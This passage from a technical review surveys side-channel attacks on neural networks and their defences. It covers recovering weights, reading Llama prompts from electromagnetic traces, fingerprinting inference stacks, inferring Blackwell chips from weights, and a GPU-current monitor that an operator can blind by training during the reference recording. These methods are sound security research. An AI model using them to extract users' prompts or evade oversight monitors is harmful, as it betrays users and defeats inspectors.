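On ResNet-18, the simulated attack failed in the second-to-last layer, even with 200,000 traces and about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost over $5,000 to rent. A partial result is still useful because the attacker can keep the layers before the point of failure and train the rest on their own data, which takes fewer labelled images than training a whole network. The attacker can tell where the extraction fails because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others.

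### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces of the small classifier. At a low noise level, they needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At twice that level, they needed about 400,000, and at four times that level, 800,000 weren't enough.

Real measurements are much noisier. To estimate by how much, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and raised the noise until their results matched the original ones. The matching level was more than 200 times the low level in the first test. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet at this noise level, using 12.24 million traces. The attack exactly recovered only 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% of those in the second.

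These figures count only exact matches, so some of the other weights may have been close enough for an approximate copy. The noise estimate also comes from BarraCUDA, and the method in *Kraken* gets more information from each trace. But *Kraken* depends on setting some inputs to zero, which an attacker can do easily only in the first layer. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better equipment and more traces will be enough to extract a whole network, and think attackers will need new methods. They suggest that networks with integer weights may be easier targets, because integer sums don't have the same rounding problem, but they didn't test any.

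### Reading text from a local language model

Attackers can also use electromagnetic measurements to find out what a network is processing. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, recovered inputs from Google's Edge TPU. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, read text from the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 while it ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The attacker uses the model's public weights to interpret the trace.

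Alhalawani and colleagues recorded traces of the model's last layer, which chooses the next token. This layer multiplies the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a matrix with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so each number is used in 128,256 multiplications. This repetition probably helps explain why a single trace can reveal a token, while CPA needs thousands or millions of traces to find a weight.

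In the preparation stage, they recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 words related to health and privacy. They converted each trace into an image of the signal's strength at each frequency over time, and trained an image classifier on these images. It identified the word in 97.2% of new traces. Classifiers trained on the raw traces were right less than 7% of the time.

This kind of classifier can only choose among the 50 words. To remove this limit, Alhalawani and colleagues trained another network to estimate the hidden state from the trace, then multiplied the estimate by the public matrix to get a score for every token. For the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary 94.3% of the time. For 25 words not in the training data, a version adjusted for new words ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of traces, but never in the top five.

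The hidden state also contains information about the user's question. Alhalawani and colleagues ran about 2.7 million prompts through their own copy of the model and trained a language model to reconstruct each prompt from the resulting hidden state, which required no measurements. They then applied this language model to hidden states estimated from traces. Every test prompt asked for "hello" followed by a single secret word, and the reconstructed prompt contained that word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. An ordinary question contains much more information, and the results don't show how much of it an attacker could recover.

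The recording conditions also favoured the attack. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock speed and used a signal from the device to mark when the last layer began. They took the training and test traces from the same collection. An attacker would have to record the victim on another day and on another Raspberry Pi, and they didn't test whether the profile would still work in that case.

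## Identifying the software, chip or workload from outside

The attacks described so far use a known stack to work out an unknown network. Someone who knows which network is running can also work out the stack, which is E in g_E. An attacker needs E to choose a matching reference profile or to exploit a known security flaw in a particular inference engine, such as vLLM. A customer may want to check that a provider uses the GPUs it advertises. Inspectors who don't trust an operator may want to know which chips it has, or whether those chips are doing the work it declared.

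Some of these inferences need no measurements of time or power, because the stack also leaves traces in the numbers that a network produces.

### Why stacks round differently

Because a chip rounds after each addition, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the earlier FP16 example, adding 0.003 to 8 gave 8, and adding another 0.003 would still give 8. If the chip instead adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 8.006 rounds up to 8.0078125.

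A matrix multiplication adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each output, and every library and chip divides that work in its own way. One example is the two running totals that Horvath and colleagues found in a Jetson Nano kernel. Another comes from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, in which Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues added up 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005. The exact total is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic an NVIDIA A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

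Such differences can identify a set-up only if they stay the same from run to run. The LessWrong post *how a bug of ai hardware may become a feature for ai* describes tests of dozens of set-ups. In nearly all of them, repeated runs with the same settings gave exactly the same bits, and changing the set-up altered the results consistently.

### How rounding changes a reply

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Rounding then changes the reply only if it reverses the order of the top two candidates, so the attacker needs questions for which those two are almost equally probable.

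Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup.

| Engine | Attention software | GPU | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

Coarse rounding in the model's number format explains these large gaps. The ratio of two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so the scores for "yes" and "no" differed by 0.5, 0 and 0.25 on the three systems. The model ran in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores only seven bits after the leading digit. Scores between 16 and 32 can therefore change only in steps of 0.125, and a few steps are enough to reverse the answer.

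### Four sets of prompts

An inference engine handles a request in several stages, and each stage runs different code. Wimbauer and colleagues wrote a set of prompts for each of four stages.

| What the prompt asks for | Prompts | Stage it tests | What the attacker records |
|---|---|---|---|
| an odd string of characters hidden in unrelated text | 1,700 | writing the reply one token at a time | whether the string is right |
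| a yes or no answer | 5,000 | reading the prompt | whether the answer is yes |
| a number hidden in a long text | 150 | reading a long prompt in several pieces | whether the number is right |
| the same sentence 100 times | 100 | reusing stored results for earlier text | how many repetitions the model wrote |

The yes or no questions isolate the reading stage because the model writes almost nothing in reply. The odd strings test the writing stage. Their tokens are rare and other tokens are nearly as likely, so small errors that build up as the model writes can change which token it picks.

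The researchers sent these prompts to 30 systems built from four engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six programs that compute the attention layers, and three GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4). Only ten pairings of engine and attention program work together, and each ran on all three GPUs. The researchers turned each reply into a number between 0 and 1 and trained three random forests, classifiers made of many decision trees that vote. One identified the engine, one the attention program and one the GPU.

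At temperature zero, the classifiers correctly identified every system's components from its replies with each of three small language models. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that this is a lookup task. Each system gives the same replies every time, and the attacker has already recorded the replies of all 30 systems.

The attacker needed as few as 113 of the 6,950 prompts to identify all three components, and about ten to identify the engine alone. The most useful prompts for Llama 3.2 were nearly all yes or no questions, while those for Qwen3-4B, which reasons before it answers, included more of the long texts.

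### When the model chooses its words at random

Chat services usually run at a temperature above zero, where the software picks at random among the likely tokens, so a changed answer may come from chance instead of rounding. The attacker can send each prompt many times and combine the classifier's predictions by vote. Wimbauer and colleagues used 50 replies per prompt, although accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20. With 113 prompts, 50 replies each would require 5,650 queries.

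| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

These averages combine very different results across models. At a temperature of 0.3, the attack identified the GPU 98% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B but only 65% with Qwen3-4B.

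The reference replies must also be generated at the temperature the target uses. When the researchers trained at one temperature above zero and tested at another, accuracy fell to between 34% and 42% for identifying the GPU, hardly better than guessing, and to between 38% and 49% for identifying the engine. An attacker can often avoid this loss because many operators leave the temperature at its default. The attacker can also estimate the temperature by repeating a prompt and measuring how much the replies vary.

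Other customers' traffic is harder to control. An engine processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes the shape of the matrices and therefore the rounding. Wimbauer and colleagues trained their classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested them on batches of 256, at temperature zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed at 94% or higher for all three components. With Qwen3-4B, it was 99% for the engine but 68% for the GPU. On a public server, the batch size can change from moment to moment, which makes identification harder than a new but constant size does.

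### What the attacker must know first

The attacker has to know which model is running, and attacks on shared GPUs can sometimes reveal this. The attacker also needs the system prompt (the operator's instructions that come before the user's text), because any change to the text changes the calculation. Wimbauer and colleagues assume that the attacker can extract the system prompt with existing methods. Their attack was still about 99.7% accurate in tests with the system prompts of realistic chatbots.

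A stricter limit is that the attacker has to run the same model on a reference copy of every stack they want to recognise. This is straightforward for open models and public engines, but not for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which run their own models on stacks that outsiders can't copy. Wimbauer and colleagues say that fingerprinting may be impossible in these cases.

An earlier method, described in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024), requires the service to return log-probabilities as well as text, which some services do. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to candidate tokens. They differ slightly between stacks even when the chosen token stays the same, so the attacker doesn't have to find questions on which the model is undecided. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write random words, split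 each log-probability into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on the results.

With Llama 3.1, the classifier had to choose between 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats (FP16 and BF16) and three ways of computing attention. It was right 83.9% of the time after 256 requests, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made errors only on FP16 combinations. BF16 rounds more coarsely, which probably makes the differences between combinations larger.

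In a more realistic test, the researchers ran SGLang on rented GPUs and collected replies through an ordinary programming interface. The classifier was 99.1% accurate across 16 combinations, which also differed in how the model was split across several GPUs. The two studies disagree about how often an attacker could use this method. Zhang and colleagues write that most services can return these probabilities, while Wimbauer and colleagues write that common deployments don't return them.

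Zhang and colleagues also tested the case where the attacker can't run the victim's model. They trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, giving it the easier task of telling four number formats apart. Average accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, depending on the models, compared with 25% for guessing. The fingerprint of a stack is therefore largely specific to the model running on it.

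The researchers' second method, for image classifiers, needs only the predicted label. It gradually changes an image until two systems label it differently, for example one as a frog and the other as a plane. The attacker then sends that image to the victim's system and reads the label it returns. This distinguished an RTX 8000 from an H100, but the researchers couldn't find such an image for the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation. Different CUDA versions on the same GPU gave identical results.

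### Why both kinds of inference can work

Differences between stacks reveal which one a system uses, but they also hinder attacks on architectures, because a reference profile from one stack is less accurate on another.

Only a few engines and GPUs are popular, and each has many users. Rounding differs between engines, but two companies that run the same engine with the same settings on the same GPU get the same results. An attacker can therefore use rounding differences to identify the stack, then build a profile on their own copy of it.

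This also makes the leak hard to close. Making all stacks round the same way would remove the fingerprint, but Wimbauer and colleagues consider this unrealistic in production because operators need different hardware and software for different budgets and speeds. Greater uniformity could also help architecture profiles transfer. Adding noise to the model or its input hides the fingerprint but causes some wrong answers. Wimbauer and colleagues consider limiting the number of queries the easiest defence, although an attacker can get around the limit by using several accounts.

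However, rounding and timing don't always vary together. The RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti round alike but may run a network at different speeds. InferNet's timing profiles transferred poorly between the RTX 8000 and the T4, although these also belong to the same generation. Two chips may therefore be hard to tell apart by their outputs, yet differ enough in timing that a profile made on one works poorly on the other.

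### Traces of a chip in published weights

Outsiders can often learn what hardware a developer used only by inferring it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site and found no public indication of the chips used to train more than 40% of them.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a small research group, found a way to recover some of this information from the weights themselves. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports signs of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence, and there are no reports that the government has granted one.

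The method relies on how a GPU fills a network with its starting weights. Before training, PyTorch gives each weight a value from a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. To save time, the GPU divides the job among many threads, and each thread has its own list of numbers. Suppose that thread A's list begins A1, A2, thread B's begins B1, B2, and so on. In simplified form, three threads and four threads would fill the first eight weights like this:

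- **three threads:** A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2, A3, B3
- **four threads:** A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2, C2, D2

The lists are the same in both cases, but most of the numbers end up in different places, so the arrangement reveals the number of threads. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per multiprocessor for a large enough job. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132 multiprocessors and so use 270,336 threads. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148 (303,104 threads), and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 (311,296 threads).

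Training changes nearly all the weights without fully erasing their starting values. Weights for tokens that never appeared in the training data stay almost exactly the same, and the others remain weakly correlated with their starting values. Even a very weak correlation is detectable across enough weights, because a correlation of *r* over *n* independent values is about *r*√*n* standard deviations above chance. A correlation of 0.001 over 2.5 billion weights would be about 50 standard deviations above chance.

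Unemployment Labs searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced each model's weights, then tested that combination on weights it had left out of the search. With about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should score about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six models scored between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations.

| Developer | Earlier model with a Hopper pattern | Newer model with a Blackwell pattern | Multiprocessors in the newer pattern |
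|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 148 and 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

Developers had disclosed the hardware for 24 models, and the method's results agreed with the disclosure every time. The group also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The six models may not be independent cases, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be a later version of it.

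The group found one other explanation, which is that AMD's MI300X, also under the export restrictions, produces the same arrangement when an operator sets it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To tell NVIDIA and AMD chips apart, the group used a small numerical difference in how they perform one of the calculations. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 377 starting values for which the two would give different results. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

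The evidence that Blackwell chips created the starting weights is therefore strong, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also says. According to Owen, TechCrunch wrote that the companies trained the models on the restricted chips, but Unemployment Labs says only that the pattern supports this conclusion and doesn't prove it. A company could create the starting weights on one machine and train on others. The group's estimate of 500 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs per training run assumes that the same hardware was used for both.

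The pattern also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems in other countries, so the findings don't establish that anyone broke export law. None of the four companies appears to have replied publicly. Separately, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports a GB300 rack at a data centre in China, but doesn't connect it to any of the six models.

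On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the US to prove where their rented GPUs are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Location checks can time a chip's replies to messages and use a secret key inside the chip to confirm which chip replied. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Fingerprinting requires differences between copies of the same chip, unlike the methods based on weights and replies, which depend on all copies behaving alike.

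### Declared work and hidden training

An international agreement on AI might allow an operator to serve a model but not to train a new one. Inspectors would then need to know what the GPUs are doing, even if the operator tried to hide it. They could measure the electric current a GPU draws, since a sensor on the supply cable doesn't depend on the operator's software.

The usual approach is to fit a classifier to examples of training and of permitted work, then apply it to the operator's chips. Two earlier studies reached 97% to 98% accuracy this way, one with current measurements and the other with routine GPU monitoring data. Both classifiers did worse against some disguises that were not in their training data. In the second study, detection of one disguised form of LoRA training fell to 43%. The classifier also has to work on the operator's chips after being trained on the inspectors'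 chips.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach in which inspectors record the supply current of the operator's own GPU while it runs the permitted work, then treat anything that looks different as suspicious. This avoids both problems, because the inspectors need no examples of hidden training and the reference comes from the chip they will monitor.

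Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an NVIDIA H200 with a sensor clamped around its supply cable. The declared work was a small language model processing prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The prohibited work included undisguised training and training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference, running the two side by side, or making the timing of the training steps irregular.

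The method divides the current into five-second windows and describes each by 25 features that don't depend on the signal's overall strength. An isolation forest scores how unusual each window is. It repeatedly splits the reference data at random points, and a window unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the level that 95% of windows in a second recording of declared work stay below. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

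This method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, whatever the disguise. On a separate test day, the operator alternated declared inference with 188 complete episodes of training that lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, but 47 of the episodes began while an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the rate on a busy server could be much higher.

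The method fails if the reference is wrong, and the kind of mistake determines whether anyone notices. When Kimpson left idle time out of both recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day, which inspectors would quickly notice. When he left idle time out of the first recording but included it in the second, the idle windows looked unusual and pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning.

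A dishonest operator can cause the same silent failure by training while the inspectors record the reference. The threshold is set at the 95% level, so it rises to the scores that training produces once training makes up about 5% of the second recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 28 minutes of declared work. The monitor then missed every window of the best-disguised case, in which training and inference ran side by side at full speed.

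Inspectors can test the monitor by running training themselves and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. This would expose the failure caused by the idle time, because the monitor in that case flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It wouldn't expose the failure involving the 90 seconds of hidden training, because the monitor in that case still flagged more than 99% of open training. The test has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as the operator's disguised training does.

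Signals change over time, so a reference recorded on the operator's own chip can still match later recordings poorly. In a rough check, Kimpson used a reference built from ten windows of one session, which wrongly flagged 29% of windows of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of that session. The main tests used recordings from several days. Classifiers from elsewhere did less well on his measurements. One, trained in an earlier study to resist disguises, flagged every window of prompt reading as training. A simpler version from the same study missed the best-disguised case entirely.

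An alarm means only that the GPU did something the operator had not declared. The monitor reacted to ordinary scientific computing much as it did to training, so inspectors would have to investigate each alarm. They would also need a reference for every permitted task. In Kimpson's test, the operator ran one model with 168 million weights on one GPU and never adapted its disguises to the monitor. A commercial operator may run many models on thousands of GPUs, and nobody has tested how large the reference would have to be in that case.

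## Changing the network's execution to mislead the attacker

Kimpson's dishonest operator hid training by changing how it ran on the GPU, and the owner of a private network can use the same idea against thieves. Obfuscation changes how a network executes without changing its outputs, so that an attacker who reads the trace reconstructs a different network. It usually needs only software, so owners can use it on chips they already have. Zhao and colleagues consider it particularly effective for protecting private designs, though it may slow the network more than other defences. However, the first tests of obfuscation used attackers who had never seen an obfuscated network.

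### Extra work that changes nothing

A simple form of obfuscation adds an identity layer, which outputs exactly what it receives. Suppose a ReLU produces the values 2, 0 and 5 in three channels at one position of an image. The owner follows it with a convolution whose 1 × 1 filters have the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The new layer computes

1·2 + 0·0 + 0·5 = 2

0·2 + 1·0 + 0·5 = 0

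0·2 + 0·0 + 1·5 = 5

A second ReLU then leaves these values unchanged, because none of them is negative. The network's output stays the same, but the GPU now runs convolution, ReLU, convolution, ReLU instead of convolution, ReLU.

An identity layer placed after the example layer with 64 filters would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, of which 64 are ones and the rest zeros. It would add about 12.8 million multiplications per image, a ninth as many as the example layer requires. The GPU performs all of them, including those by zero.

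Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, combined this change with seven others.

| Change | What the owner does | Why the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a layer | divides it into two or four smaller layers | the network joins or adds the partial results |
| Identity layer | inserts a layer after a ReLU | its output equals its input |
| Zero layer | adds a side branch whose weights are all zero | the branch adds nothing to the result |
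| Selective fusion | stops the compiler merging some operations | the same operations run in separate kernels |
| Widening a layer | duplicates some of its filters | the next layer's weights compensate for the copies |
| Widening filters | surrounds 3 × 3 filters with zeros to make them 5 × 5 | the zeros contribute nothing |
| Dummy addition | adds a matrix of zeros to the output | adding zero has no effect |
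| Altered schedule | cuts a multiplication into tiles of another shape | the tiles cover the same products |

The first four mainly disguise the layer sequence, and the last four disguise the layers' sizes. The network's answers stay the same apart from rounding, which can change when the GPU adds the products in a different order.

Li and colleagues ran TVM's automatic tuner with 200, 400 and 800 trials, and it found the same schedule each time, so the owner has to alter the schedule deliberately. Some alternative schedules hid the layer while adding little running time or memory traffic, but one greatly increased both.

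### Searching within a latency budget

Applying every change to every layer would make the network much slower. On single convolutions, splitting a layer into four added 38% to 49% to its running time, an identity layer added 39% to 89%, and a zero layer added 70% to 130%. Selective fusion added the least, about 15%. NeurObfuscator therefore searches for the combination of changes that misleads the attacker most within a latency budget, the extra time per answer that the owner will accept.

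It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 16 random combinations of changes, runs each resulting network on the GPU, and has a set of sequence predictors like DeepSniffer's read the traces. It keeps the best combinations, mixes them to make new ones, and alters these slightly at random. After about 20 rounds, the scores stop improving. The score of a combination is

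score = LER / (ε + ((T − (1 + B)·T\*) / T\*)²)

where LER is averaged over the predictors, T\* is the original running time, T is the new one, B is the budget and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score falls as the running time moves away from the budget in either direction, so the search tends to use the whole allowance.

With a budget of 2% on an RTX 3090, NeurObfuscator raised the LER for ResNet-18 to 2.44. This corresponds to 44 edits across the network's 18 labelled layers, or more than two errors per layer. The predictors had exact measurements of time, memory traffic and cache use, and made almost no errors on undisguised networks.

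The added operations can't easily explain so many errors. If all 18 layers took equal time, a 2% limit on added running time would allow roughly one of them to be split into four, which adds only four operations. Many of the 44 edits therefore probably come from predictors misidentifying kernels unlike those in their training data. An attacker could correct such mistakes by training the predictors on disguised networks.

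Li and colleagues also tested how well the changes hide a layer's size. They trained a random forest on about 50,000 convolution traces to estimate the numbers of input and output channels. Obfuscating a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels slowed it by 2% and led the random forest to estimate 207 and 93. The researchers did not establish whether an attacker could still use the wrong architecture.

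### Learning to undo the obfuscation

NeurObfuscator's code is public, so an attacker can run it. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) used it to disguise 2,000 random networks, then trained a translation model on most of the resulting pairs of original and disguised layer sequences. The model works like language translation software, except that each "word" is a layer with its type and dimensions.

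A sequence predictor first produces the disguised sequence from the victim's trace, and the translation model then estimates the original sequence from it. Translation reduced the average LER from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks outside the model's training data, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. The tests assumed that the attacker read all layer dimensions correctly, so they measure only how well the attack recovers the sequence.

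These starting values are also much lower than the 2.44 for ResNet-18, even though NeurObfuscator increased the latency of the four known networks by 37% on average. The ResNet-18 result therefore poorly predicts how well the tool protects other networks.

Ahmadi and colleagues trained the recovered version of VGG-11 and found it only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the original. The disguised version didn't learn at all in 30 epochs. They also used each version to make adversarial images against the original network. Images made on the disguised version succeeded 0.3% of the time, while those made on the recovered version succeeded about 52% of the time on average and 75% at most.

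However, images made on ResNet-34, a public network, succeeded 88% of the time. For this purpose, the attacker would have done better to download ResNet-34 than to read a trace, and hiding the architecture wouldn't have helped the owner. Obfuscation matters more when the attacker wants the architecture itself.

### What secret randomness would have to add

NeuroUnlock works for the same reason that DeepSniffer does. If h is the obfuscation tool, the attacker now sees

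trace = g_E(h(architecture)) + noise

An attacker with a copy of h can also learn to reverse its effects. A public tool that treats similar networks similarly becomes another standard component of the stack.

Cryptographers avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key. Obfuscation would need a similar secret, made up of random choices that the attacker can't predict or reproduce. Ahmadi and colleagues built such a defence, called ReDLock. For every layer, it uses three separate coin tosses to decide whether to split the layer, whether to add an identity layer, and whether to add a zero layer. It produces 20 versions of the network this way and keeps the one that causes the most errors in a sequence predictor.

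The attacker doesn't have to guess the coin tosses, which have 2^54 possible outcomes (about 18 million billion) for 18 layers, so randomness helps only where the disguised sequence fits several plausible originals. If the recovered sequence has two convolutions that take the same input, each with 32 filters, followed by a Concat, and the rest of the network looks like a VGG, this is almost certainly a split layer with 64 filters, and the attacker can merge the halves. A 1 × 1 convolution after a ReLU is harder to recognize as a disguise, because many real networks contain one.

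ReDLock resisted translation better than NeurObfuscator did. Translation reduced the LER only from 0.74 to 0.60 on random networks and to 0.64 on the four known ones. But ReDLock roughly doubled the latency, because it chooses changes without considering how much latency they add. Adversarial images made on the recovered version of VGG-11 still succeeded 40% of the time.

The owner also has to decide how often to generate a new random disguise. If every run used a new one, an attacker could compare the traces to find the layers that appear in all of them. A disguise that never changes avoids this, but gives the attacker unlimited time to study it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that use a secret key to disguise a language model's calculations on an untrusted chip, where changing the key more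 often can make extraction easier. That work doesn't consider side channels, so the parallel is only suggestive.

### Making the layers look alike

An owner could also try to give all layers the same pattern, instead of giving each layer a misleading one. If every kernel took the same time and moved the same amount of data, an attacker who measured only time and data volume could count the kernels but not tell them apart. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) aims for this uniformity with the same kinds of changes that ReDLock uses.

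DNN-Alias measures the running time, memory reads and memory writes of every kernel, then calculates the standard deviation of each measurement across the network. Its genetic algorithm looks for changes that reduce these standard deviations within a latency budget. Unlike NeurObfuscator, it doesn't use a particular attack to score the candidates, so its result should depend less on the defender's guess about what the attacker will do.

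In practice, the layers remained far from identical. In ResNet-20, the standard deviation of the running times fell by only 32%. This still made a sequence predictor much less accurate on an RTX 2080 Ti. Across the four known networks, its average LER rose from 0.05 without protection to 1.7 with a latency budget of 20% and 1.96 with a budget of 60%.

The obfuscated layer sequences differed from the originals by an average LER of only 0.1, so nearly all the errors came from the predictor misreading the trace. This supports the suspicion about NeurObfuscator's 44 edits. A predictor trained on networks that DNN-Alias had balanced might make far fewer errors.

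Ahmadi and colleagues ran NeuroUnlock against DNN-Alias and report a remaining LER of 0.9 in their results but 1.1 in their introduction. Both are much higher than the 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. But they don't say whether they retrained the translation model on networks disguised by DNN-Alias. If they didn't, the test shows only that a model trained on one disguise does badly on another.

The attacker could still use the recovered version of VGG-11 to make adversarial images, which succeeded 51% of the time on average, about as often as those against NeurObfuscator.

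### When the wrong architecture is good enough

A high LER means that the attacker has the wrong architecture, but that architecture may still perform well. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) gives the example of a network that classified 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Disguising its architecture to look as different as possible produced an architecture that reached 93.02% when trained from scratch, so the attacker would have ended up with a more accurate network than the owner's.

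ObfuNAS therefore searches for a disguised architecture that trains badly. The owner can set the weights of added parts by hand so that they don't change the network's output, but the thief doesn't have those weights and must train the whole architecture. The owner can add a shortcut between two parallel layers and multiply its data by zero. In the thief's copy, the shortcut carries real data and interferes with training. The owner can also replace an average-pooling layer with a convolution. A 3 × 3 average is the same as a convolution whose nine weights are all 1/9, but the thief would have to learn those values.

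Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker reads the disguised architecture perfectly and can train it as well as the owner could. They tested the idea on collections of architectures whose accuracy other researchers had already measured or could predict.

| Collection | Loss of accuracy for the thief | Extra arithmetic for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points | 0 to 14% |
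| NAS-Bench-301 | 1.0 to 1.4 points | 20% to 50% |
| AlphaNet | less than 0.4 points, with slight gains in some cases | 12% to 39% |

On NAS-Bench-101, disguising three networks with NeurObfuscator's methods raised the attacker's accuracy for two of them, by 2.5 and 2.1 points. The comparison left out selective fusion and altered schedules, which change the trace but not the architecture.

This seems to contradict the NeuroUnlock tests, where the disguised version of VGG-11 didn't learn at all. But Ahmadi and colleagues trained it in one set-up, while Zhou and colleagues looked up or predicted accuracies for many architectures, using results from networks that other researchers had trained carefully. A thief can adjust the training settings when a network fails to learn, so one failed run is weak evidence that its architecture is useless.

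Even ObfuNAS offers modest protection by its own measure. A loss of one or two points matters to a company competing for the highest accuracy, but it wouldn't deter someone who wants a working copy. ObfuNAS had almost no effect on AlphaNet, whose networks contain shortcuts that make deep networks easier to train.

### Rescheduling work on an FPGA

*NNReArch* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) rearranges a network's existing work to protect it from an attacker with an electromagnetic probe, whereas the changes described so far mostly add work. It uses VTA, an open-source accelerator design, on the PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board.

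A convolution on VTA produces groups of bursts separated by pauses. Its running time is

time = M × (N × w + S)

where M is the number of groups, N is the number of bursts in each, w is the length of a burst and S is the length of the pause. VTA handles 16 input channels at a time, so a layer with 256 input channels normally produces 16 bursts per group. If the compiler splits those channels into two blocks, each group has eight bursts, the same number as for an unsplit layer with 128 channels.

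Luo and colleagues used such coincidences to make two different layers look the same. One had 256 input and output channels and 14 × 14 data, and the other had 128 channels and 28 × 28 data. With 3 × 3 filters, both need about 116 million multiplications. After choosing suitable schedules, they lengthened each pause in the first layer by about 0.35 milliseconds, which made the two traces indistinguishable.

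NNReArch has two modes. Its balanced mode gives identical layers different schedules, so an attacker who has worked out one layer can't reuse the result for the others. For VGG-19, this increased the number of candidates an attacker would have to try from 62,559 to 169,712 and the running time by 3.06%. The secure mode also makes half of the convolutional layers imitate layers of other sizes, and increases the running time by 15.42%.

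The number of candidates grows 2.71-fold, which is small for an automated search. Kurian and colleagues' attack on the Edge TPU tried 5,530 candidates in about three hours. At that rate, searching the larger set would take nearly four days instead of a day and a half. The secure mode should be much stronger, but Luo and colleagues didn't run an attack against either mode.

Because the studies differ in their platforms and attackers, their scores don't show which defence is best.

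| Defence | Tested on | Reported cost | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
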